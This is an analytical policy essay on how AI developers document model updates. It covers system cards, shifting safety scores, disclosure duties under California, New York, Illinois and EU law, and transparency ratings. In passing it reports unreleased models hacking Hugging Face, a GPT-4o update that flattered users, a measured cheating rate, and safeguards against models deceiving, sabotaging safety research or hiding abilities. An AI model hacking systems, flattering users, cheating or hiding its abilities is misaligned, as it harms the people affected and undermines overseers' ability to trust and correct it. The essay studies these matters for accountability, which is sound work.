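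It is unclear why the numbers changed. OpenAI may have updated the older models, but that is doubtful for GPT-5.1 Thinking, which it removed from ChatGPT on 11 March. It would be strange to greatly improve a model's handling of crime while retiring it. The tests may have changed, which OpenAI also warns about, but all nine of GPT-5.4 Thinking's scores on these requests are identical in March and April, to three decimal places. Either the tests were the same and something else affected the older models, or OpenAI copied GPT-5.4 Thinking's results from the previous card and compared them with scores from a newer run. In the second case, even comparisons within the April card would be unreliable.

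The software that grades the answers also makes mistakes. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hate in April, and OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. OpenAI marked the number with an asterisk and explained the error, but readers can't tell whether similar errors affected the older models' scores.

OpenAI has a good reason to use recent versions for comparison, because someone deciding whether to switch models cares about the one they have now, not the one OpenAI released six months ago. But the columns usually have no dates. In its August 2026 card, OpenAI solved this for GPT-5.5 Instant by giving the launch version, the May update and the June update a column each. Google had similarly put two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro side by side in May 2025.

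Even with separate columns, readers can't tell whether a changed score comes from the model or the test. To find out, the developer has to keep the old model and run it on both the old and new tests. Anthropic did this on a small scale when it changed its virology test and published both sets of scores for Opus 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI could do the same for a few important categories, or at least add a note whenever an old model's score moves by more than a few points.

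## What does the law require when a model is updated?

Since January 2026, California has required developers of the largest AI models to publish a safety document whenever they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" one. New York and Illinois will have the same rule from January 2027. The EU also requires a report, but it goes mainly to regulators. The state laws largely let developers decide which modifications are substantial, and there is no public record of a fine for a missing or late document.

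### California's transparency reports

California's SB 53 covers "frontier models", a category that depends on how much computing the developer used in training. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys the model. A card published six weeks after release, like the one for Grok 4, would miss that deadline. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, by contrast, sets no deadline.

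Every frontier developer has to include seven basic facts: its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A normal launch post contains most of these. Large developers, which ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* defines as those with annual gross revenue over $500 million, also have to summarise:

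- the assessments of catastrophic risk that they carried out under their own safety framework
- the results
- how far outside evaluators were involved
- what else they did to follow the framework for this model

A developer can put all of this in a system card or model card, which counts as the transparency report. But a card can meet the legal standard while leaving out most of what current cards contain. The summaries only have to cover catastrophic risk (roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident). Neither the law nor OpenAI's own promises require results on self-harm, for example.

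Developers can also redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

The hardest question is what "substantially modified" means. SB 53 requires each large developer to explain in its published framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to need a report. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework meets its SB 53 duties, but the May 2026 version gives no test for this. The closest passage covers optional "light touch" evaluations.

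This gap matters for updates like the one to GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026, which has no known safety document of its own. OpenAI could reasonably argue that the new version wasn't substantially modified, because a change in writing style has no effect on catastrophic risk. It may also have trained the model with too little computing power for the law to apply, and outsiders can't check either point.

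The duty to publish arises when a developer deploys a model, so new evidence about an unchanged model doesn't trigger it. If researchers discover that a year-old model is much better at hacking than its card suggests, the developer doesn't have to publish a new transparency report. SB 53 does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

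The penalties are small relative to a large developer's revenue. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to the penalty. It applies to a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited statement or breaks its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers have to publish the seven basic facts, but this section sets no penalty if they don't.

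### New York and Illinois from January 2027

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Lawmakers had replaced much of the original text with text from California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the two laws now cover the same models. The report is due at the same time in both states, and a system card can serve as the report in either.

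The threshold is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Companies that only use, host or build on other companies' models are exempt. If OpenAI retrains a model that a bank uses in its chatbot, OpenAI may have to produce a report, but the bank doesn't.

New York also expects developers to describe when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But the act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules to implement it, and the office might be able to use this power to set one test for all developers.

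The transparency report section of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315, is almost identical to California's, except that large developers must provide their summaries in a machine-readable format. This could make it easier to compare an update with the previous model, though only if developers report the same tests in both summaries.

From 2028, large developers in Illinois also have to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor gets access to the unredacted documents and checks whether the developer complied with the whole section, including the duty to publish reports for substantially modified models. An auditor could ask why a developer treated a particular update as minor. The developer has to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The maximum penalty is $1 million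 for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The text of the Illinois act supports a start date of 1 January 2027 for the reports. The act takes effect that day, and only the duties to have a framework and an audit start later, on 1 January 2028. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which the law firm wrote before the governor signed the bill, gives the 2028 date for the reports. A developer might not yet have an Illinois framework to report on in 2027, but large developers already need one in California.

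### The EU's model reports

Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models by following a voluntary code of practice or in some other way. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

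According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer that follows the code must give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, before it puts a model on the market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code also requires the full risk management process before a significant update.

The developer has to update the report if something has materially undermined its reasons for accepting the model's risks. The deadline in the code's July 2025 text depends on the cause. If the developer changes the model on purpose, for example by training it further, it has to finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before it offers the changed model. For other causes, such as a serious incident, it has a "reasonable" amount of time. It then has five business days to give the AI Office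 the updated report. OpenAI copied the test for when an update is required into its own framework, but not the rule about deliberate changes or the five-day deadline.

The EU rule is better than California's in one important way, because it accounts for new evidence that can make a report out of date even if the model hasn't changed. But it is much worse for the public, because developers only have to publish a summary of a Model Report if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They don't have to publish one for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. A developer could therefore follow the code for a routine update without telling its customers anything.

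The EU's rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, when the Commission could begin to request information, demand access to models or order recalls (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). For models already on the market, enforcement starts a year later (Hill, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). This later date applies to the original releases of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both came out before August 2025.

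### Would GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro need a document today?

Suppose OpenAI released a model like GPT-4.1 in December 2026, or Google opened one like Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experiment. California would require the developer to publish a report if training the model took more than 10²⁶ operations, but outsiders can't find out whether it did.

| Question | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, experimental release | Is the answer public? |
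|---|---|---|---|
| Did training take more than 10²⁶ operations? | Unknown | Unknown | No, neither company gave a figure at release |
| Did the developer deploy the model? | Yes, through the API | Yes, in the Gemini app and AI Studio | Yes |
| Was it new or substantially modified? | Very probably | Yes | Mostly, but OpenAI could call GPT-4.1 an update of GPT-4o |
| Did the developer have revenue over $500 million? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

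OpenAI's original defence of GPT-4.1 would be irrelevant, because the legal definition of a frontier model depends on the amount of computing used, not on how the model compares with others. But if GPT-4.1 was below the computing threshold, OpenAI would not have to publish a report, however much better the model was than GPT-4o at programming. The smaller mini and nano versions would be even more likely to be exempt.

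Under the Illinois act, a developer must count the computing used for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, not just the computing used for the latest update. Once a model exceeds the threshold, every later version built on it does too.

Google's "experimental" label would probably not exempt a release either. Under the Illinois act, which follows California's closely, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available for others to use, unless the main purpose is to research, develop or evaluate it. A trial with a few hundred testers could qualify for this exception, but it would be hard to argue that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to everyone with the Gemini app mainly to evaluate it.

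The limited release of Gemini 4 Carbon to cyber defenders, without a listed card, is harder to judge. If the defenders were using Carbon to protect real systems, the exception doesn't seem to apply. But Google could have published the required information elsewhere on its website, and outsiders don't know how much computing power it used, so the missing card alone doesn't show a violation.

Even a report published on time might have disclosed little. For GPT-4.1, OpenAI would have had to summarise its assessment of risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, but not necessarily publish the poor jailbreak score that came out a month later. Google would have had to summarise whatever assessments it had made under its framework by 25 March 2025. If it was then relying on the results for Gemini 2.0, it could truthfully have said only that. But users would at least have known on the first day that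 the new tests weren't finished.

The EU's lower threshold makes both models more likely to be covered. If they were, the AI Office would get a full Model Report before release, and the public might get a summary.

### Enforcement so far

The clearest allegation under SB 53 is about an update that did have a system card. OpenAI published the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) on 5 February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the coding model was the first to reach the High threshold for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

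OpenAI defended itself by citing the system card, which says a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company told Fortune that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the card clarified what OpenAI had meant. It added that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts agreed.

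The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove this, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI had admitted that it had no definitive test. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find the wording ambiguous.

OpenAI may be right about what it originally meant by its rule, but a system card is a bad place to settle the question, because OpenAI was using the same document to show that it had followed the rule. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so OpenAI could have clarified the wording before the release.

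California's Attorney General has not publicly taken a position on the allegation. The office told Fortune that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation, and there is no public sign that it has acted since. It is unclear whether the Midas Project ever filed a formal complaint.

A similar allegation might be harder to bring now. The Midas Project based its allegation on the Preparedness Framework, but since May 2026 OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the law. If it failed to follow one of those practices, it might not be violating the framework that California can enforce.

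In the most serious incident of 2026, OpenAI's unreleased models hacked Hugging Face in July. No disclosure rule in SB 53 applied, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In August, OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models in training or evaluation by requiring developers to monitor them for serious incidents, which is different from requiring a system card for them.

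On 16 November the California Attorney General sued OpenAI over the attack. The cover page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reported that the state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

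## How do outside assessors rate the record, and should every update have a card?

Outside assessors give the leading developers mediocre marks for transparency, but none of the main ratings measures how well or how quickly a developer documents updates. The debate over whether every update needs a card therefore depends mostly on individual cases. These cases support publishing some test results with every update, but they don't show that every update needs a full card.

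### What the ratings measure

The most detailed rating is an annual scorecard run by researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. A company gets a point for each kind of information it discloses, such as the size of its training data or its policy on whistleblowers. Two team members scored each indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then contest the results or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

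The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14, and Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta scored between 26 and 46. The drop since 2024 is hard to interpret because the team made several questions stricter and kept only nine of the old indicators unchanged. But Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, reports that companies also cooperated less, with 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit a report, down from 74%.

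Two of the 100 indicators are directly about updates. One is whether the company publishes a change log, and all 13 companies got that point. The definition doesn't mention safety, so OpenAI's note about the "response style and quality" of GPT-5.5 Instant could presumably earn the point. The other is whether the company explains how it numbers and retires versions, which at least six companies, including Meta and xAI, didn't do.

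A third indicator gives a company a point if it tests a model's risks before release and publishes the results at the same time as the model. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned the point. Google did not, which fits its late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This indicator comes closer to measuring delay than anything else in the ratings, but it gives a card that is one day late the same score as one that is six weeks late.

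Wan and colleagues scored only one flagship model per company, chosen as of May 2025, so their index misses the cases that people argue about most. OpenAI's model was o3, so the company got the point for timely risk results even though it had released GPT-4.1 without a card two days earlier.

The other major rating relies on expert judgment. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. They used 37 indicators in six areas, but could decide how much weight to give each one. None of the indicators is about documenting model updates. The closest is whether companies publish their system prompts, including earlier versions.

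The table shows some results from both ratings. The percentages are the share of points each company earned.

| Company | Transparency index 2025: risks | Transparency index 2025: release | Safety index 2026: risk assessment | Safety index 2026: information sharing | Safety index 2026: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60% | 75% | C+ | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 60% | 63% | C+ | B- | C |
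| Google | 20% | 88% | C+ | B- | C |
| Meta | 20% | 50% | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Alibaba | 0% | 63% | F | D | D- |
| xAI | 0% | 50% | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 20% | 63% | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0% | 38% | F | D- | F |

The category headings can mislead. Google has the best score in the table for "release", which covers items such as change logs, terms of use and product roadmaps, while its late risk results count against it under "risks". In the safety index, "information sharing" includes whether a company signed the EU's code of practice, how it lobbies on AI laws and whether it endorsed a statement against building superintelligence, so a company could raise that grade without publishing anything more about its models. The Future of Life Institute also acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

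xAI does much better in the *AI Transparency Atlas* from December 2025. Mamirov and colleagues put its documentation at about 80% complete, in the same group as Anthropic's. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, an article about the transparency index, reports that xAI shares no information about its models' risks. Both findings may be right. The transparency index covers Grok 3, while Mamirov and colleagues reviewed Grok 4.1, which came out after xAI had started to publish cards. The methods also differ. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models vote on whether public documents covered each topic in detail, and that rewards coverage more than quality.

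Their scoring gives 3 points out of 100 to a model's version and how it developed from earlier ones, compared with 4 for jailbreak tests alone. They also write that versioning is "ad hoc or entirely absent", but they don't measure this. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025), which compared ten model cards with 26 ethics guidelines, gives their remark some support. Under several of the guidelines, developers should explain how they will keep a model accurate over time, but none of the ten cards did. The sample was small and consisted of open models, such as OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, so the finding may not apply to the largest developers' cards.

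Free Systems' trading cards are more useful for comparing versions. They cover 28 models from nine developers, with separate entries for some small steps, such as Muse Spark 1.2 and 1.3. But the index gives only the month for each model, so it doesn't show how late a system card was. According to the Future of Life Institute, two projects that followed developers' safety work in detail, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, were last updated in September 2025.

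Rating updates would need different information, including the date of the first card, the version tested and whether the developer repeated its tests. Some of this information already exists. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an evidence sheet for an earlier edition of its index, records that Anthropic ran the final round of tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released.

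Collecting such information needn't be expensive. Mamirov and colleagues scored 50 models for less than $3 in total. Wan and colleagues used an AI agent alongside their own searches. On average, it found extra information on 13 indicators per company and missed information on 8. People still had to check the agent's results because some were irrelevant, but a tracker that checked every release for a few facts would take much less work than scoring 100 indicators.

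### Why length is a poor measure

Without a good rating, readers may resort to comparing cards by page count. The card for Fable 5 has 319 pages, and the one for Gemini 3.5 Flash has seven. Free Systems lists "28k words" for GPT-6 Astra, presumably the length of its card.

These counts aren't comparable, because developers divide their material differently. Anthropic puts safety tests, ordinary benchmarks and a chapter on the model's welfare in one file. Google's card is seven pages long and refers readers to two other cards, and Google published a separate report of more than 90 pages for Gemini 4 Argon. A card can look more thorough if the company adds benchmark charts, and less thorough if it moves the safety results elsewhere.

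Length is also a poor guide to the quality of the reasoning. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a reviewer complained that the reasoning linking a test to a particular risk "is usually absent". Samadi similarly argues in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that system cards need a clearer connection between evidence and claims more than they need extra pages.

The most useful information about an update can be very short. Claude Opus 4.1's 22-page addendum presented the old and new models' results together. One line with GPT-4.1's StrongReject score would have warned customers about the model's main known weakness.

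### Can developers keep up with their own releases?

Developers who publish selectively are short of time. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days, and some safety tests take longer than that. Outside testing in particular seems to have become rushed. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. In 2026, SecureBio tested early versions of GPT-5.5 for about a week, and METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5. The comparison is rough because recruiting experts isn't the same as giving them access, and many developers don't disclose how long their testers had.

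Writing the document takes work too. Mamirov and colleagues point out that engineers, safety staff and communications staff usually work separately, so someone has to collect information from all of them. One company that declined to take part in the transparency index told Wan and colleagues that its team was too busy to prepare a report.

Anthropic published at least five full cards between 30 June and 11 November 2026, about one every four weeks. It did this partly by skipping expensive trials when it thought they were unlikely to change its conclusions. Writer and AI21 Labs placed second and third in the transparency index, well ahead of Google and OpenAI, which are far larger. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how highly a company prioritizes transparency.

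Lack of time can justify running fewer tests on a small update, but not withholding results the developer already has, because publishing a table of scores takes only hours or days. A developer with no scores for an update also can't know that the update is small.

### Do small updates change the risks?

For the most severe risks, the published results mostly support the developers who want to skip cards. Claude Opus 4.1 and the May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro were barely better at hacking than the versions they replaced. If every small update were like these, repeating expensive weapons and hacking tests each time would waste effort.

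This evidence comes only from updates that developers chose to document, which may not be typical. It is also hard to tell in advance which updates are small. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was good enough at hacking that Anthropic added new safeguards, even though its name suggests a modest step from Sonnet 5.

The case for publishing with every update is much stronger for everyday behaviour. A model can start giving worse advice without becoming more intelligent. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 made the model flatter its users, and the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in simulated conversations about self-harm. Training a model to improve one quality often affects others. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes recent research in which improving safety reduced accuracy and improving privacy reduced fairness, and notes that there is no framework for handling these trade-offs.

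OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery only after the update had reached users, and withdrew the update within days. A developer could argue that monitoring like this catches problems faster than any document, but flattery is unusually visible. If an update made a model handle eating disorders slightly worse, the change would be much harder to spot from complaints on social media.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose a model fails 20 of the 400 conversations in a safety test, or 5%, and each of the next four updates adds six failures. None of these steps is statistically significant, so a developer that compares each version only with the one before could honestly report "no significant change" four times. But the last version fails 44 conversations, or 11%, which is a statistically significant increase over the first.

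Publishing a card with every update solves this problem only if the developer compares each new model with the previous version and also with an older one that stays the baseline for several updates. Anthropic's old rule of running full tests after six months of accumulated improvements was based on a similar idea, but it covered dangerous capabilities, not everyday behaviour.

### Would more documents bury the important ones?

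If OpenAI published a full card for every change to ChatGPT, few people would read them all. Customers already had to look at three documents to follow GPT-6 Luna through its first five weeks. Journalists and researchers also have limited time, so they could easily miss a serious finding in the ninth card of the year.

Nobody seems to have tested how often readers miss important findings in these documents, but they can miss them in long cards too. The Fable 5 card is over 300 pages long, and Anthropic took 16 days to correct the alignment risk rating in the card's summary. Even the company's own staff can overlook a mistake in one of the main conclusions of a document that long.

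The risk of burying information is therefore a better argument against full cards for small updates than against short cards. A page that lists what changed and puts the worst changes first makes an important result easier to find. Using the same headings each time would also help.

### Can outsiders check that nothing important changed?

When a developer publishes nothing, outsiders have to trust its judgment that an update didn't matter. Fortune made this point about GPT-4.1. OpenAI had tested GPT-4o and found its risks low enough for release, then advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable. Without a report, nobody outside the company could know whether the new model had crossed a threshold, though its benchmark results made that unlikely.

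Outsiders can run some tests, as SplxAI did within eight days of GPT-4.1's release, but they usually can't test a version that the developer has withdrawn or a model without its safety training. Testing without safety training is especially important for dangerous capabilities, because a refusal can hide what a model can do.

Publishing results only partly solves this problem. Of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored, only IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests. Readers have to trust the other companies' published numbers, much as they would have to trust a statement that nothing changed.

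Numbers are still better than assurances because they are specific enough to be proved wrong. Anthropic published a cheating rate for Opus 4 and later corrected it. If it had written only that the model rarely cheated, there might have been nothing to correct.

### What could developers publish instead of a full card?

**A short addendum with a fixed set of tests** would address most of the objections. Anthropic did something similar for Opus 4.1, and xAI reuses the same refusal test in several cards. Mamirov and colleagues propose that developers publish a common core of 20 to 30 fields for all important models, including intended uses, exact benchmark names and known risks, and also release it in a machine-readable format. They chose this over a completely new framework, which they thought few companies would adopt, and a global legal standard, which they thought would take too long to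 agree on.

Mamirov and colleagues' proposal would suit updates well, though they didn't design it specifically for that purpose. If every version had the file they propose, anyone could compare two versions automatically. The file's core would need to include safety scores for the old and new models, since a list of known risks may stay the same while the model gets worse at handling them.

Fixed tests become less useful as models improve, and they miss problems that nobody has thought to test for. A developer could reduce this risk by stating in a sentence what it changed in training and adding at least one test aimed at that change.

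**Reports on a fixed schedule** are better for severe risks. Anthropic already publishes a risk report every three to six months, and OpenAI has promised to review its reports for regulators every six months. A fixed schedule lets one round of expensive tests cover many updates and makes gradual change easier to see. But a schedule measured in months is too slow for a model that the developer replaces after a week, because people would stop using the model before they could read about it.

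**A published statement of why an update has no card** would take the least work of the options. No major developer is known to publish one routinely. Steven Adler came close to asking for one when he requested that OpenAI be clearer about dropping its earlier commitment, and California requires large developers to explain in general how they decide whether a modification is substantial. Neither would make a company give its reasons for each update. Google gives such reasons for individual tests, as in its card for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

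Such a statement should name the exact version, describe what changed and list the tests the developer ran. Otherwise it could be true and still leave out what customers need, as with OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1.

The table shows how each option might have worked for three updates that had no card when they came out.

| Update | Short addendum on the day of release | Report every three to six months | Statement of why there is no card |
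|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | Would probably have shown the low StrongReject score a month earlier | Would probably have come later than the scores OpenAI published in May | OpenAI gave its reasons to the press, but didn't mention jailbreaks |
| GPT-4o, late April 2025 | Standard tests would have missed the flattery; a note on the new training reward might have revealed it | Too late, since OpenAI withdrew the update within days | Would probably have called the update subtle, as OpenAI expected it to be |
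| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Would have shown the better scores on sexual content and gore | Might have come no sooner than the August card, ten weeks after the update | Could have been accurate about severe risks without mentioning the better scores |

The short addendum works best in all three cases, although for GPT-4o it would have helped only if OpenAI had described how it changed the training. A developer could combine it with scheduled reports, running quick behaviour tests for every update and saving the expensive trials for the reports. The developer would also need a rule for running those trials early, for example when a model scores much higher than expected on a hacking or biology benchmark.
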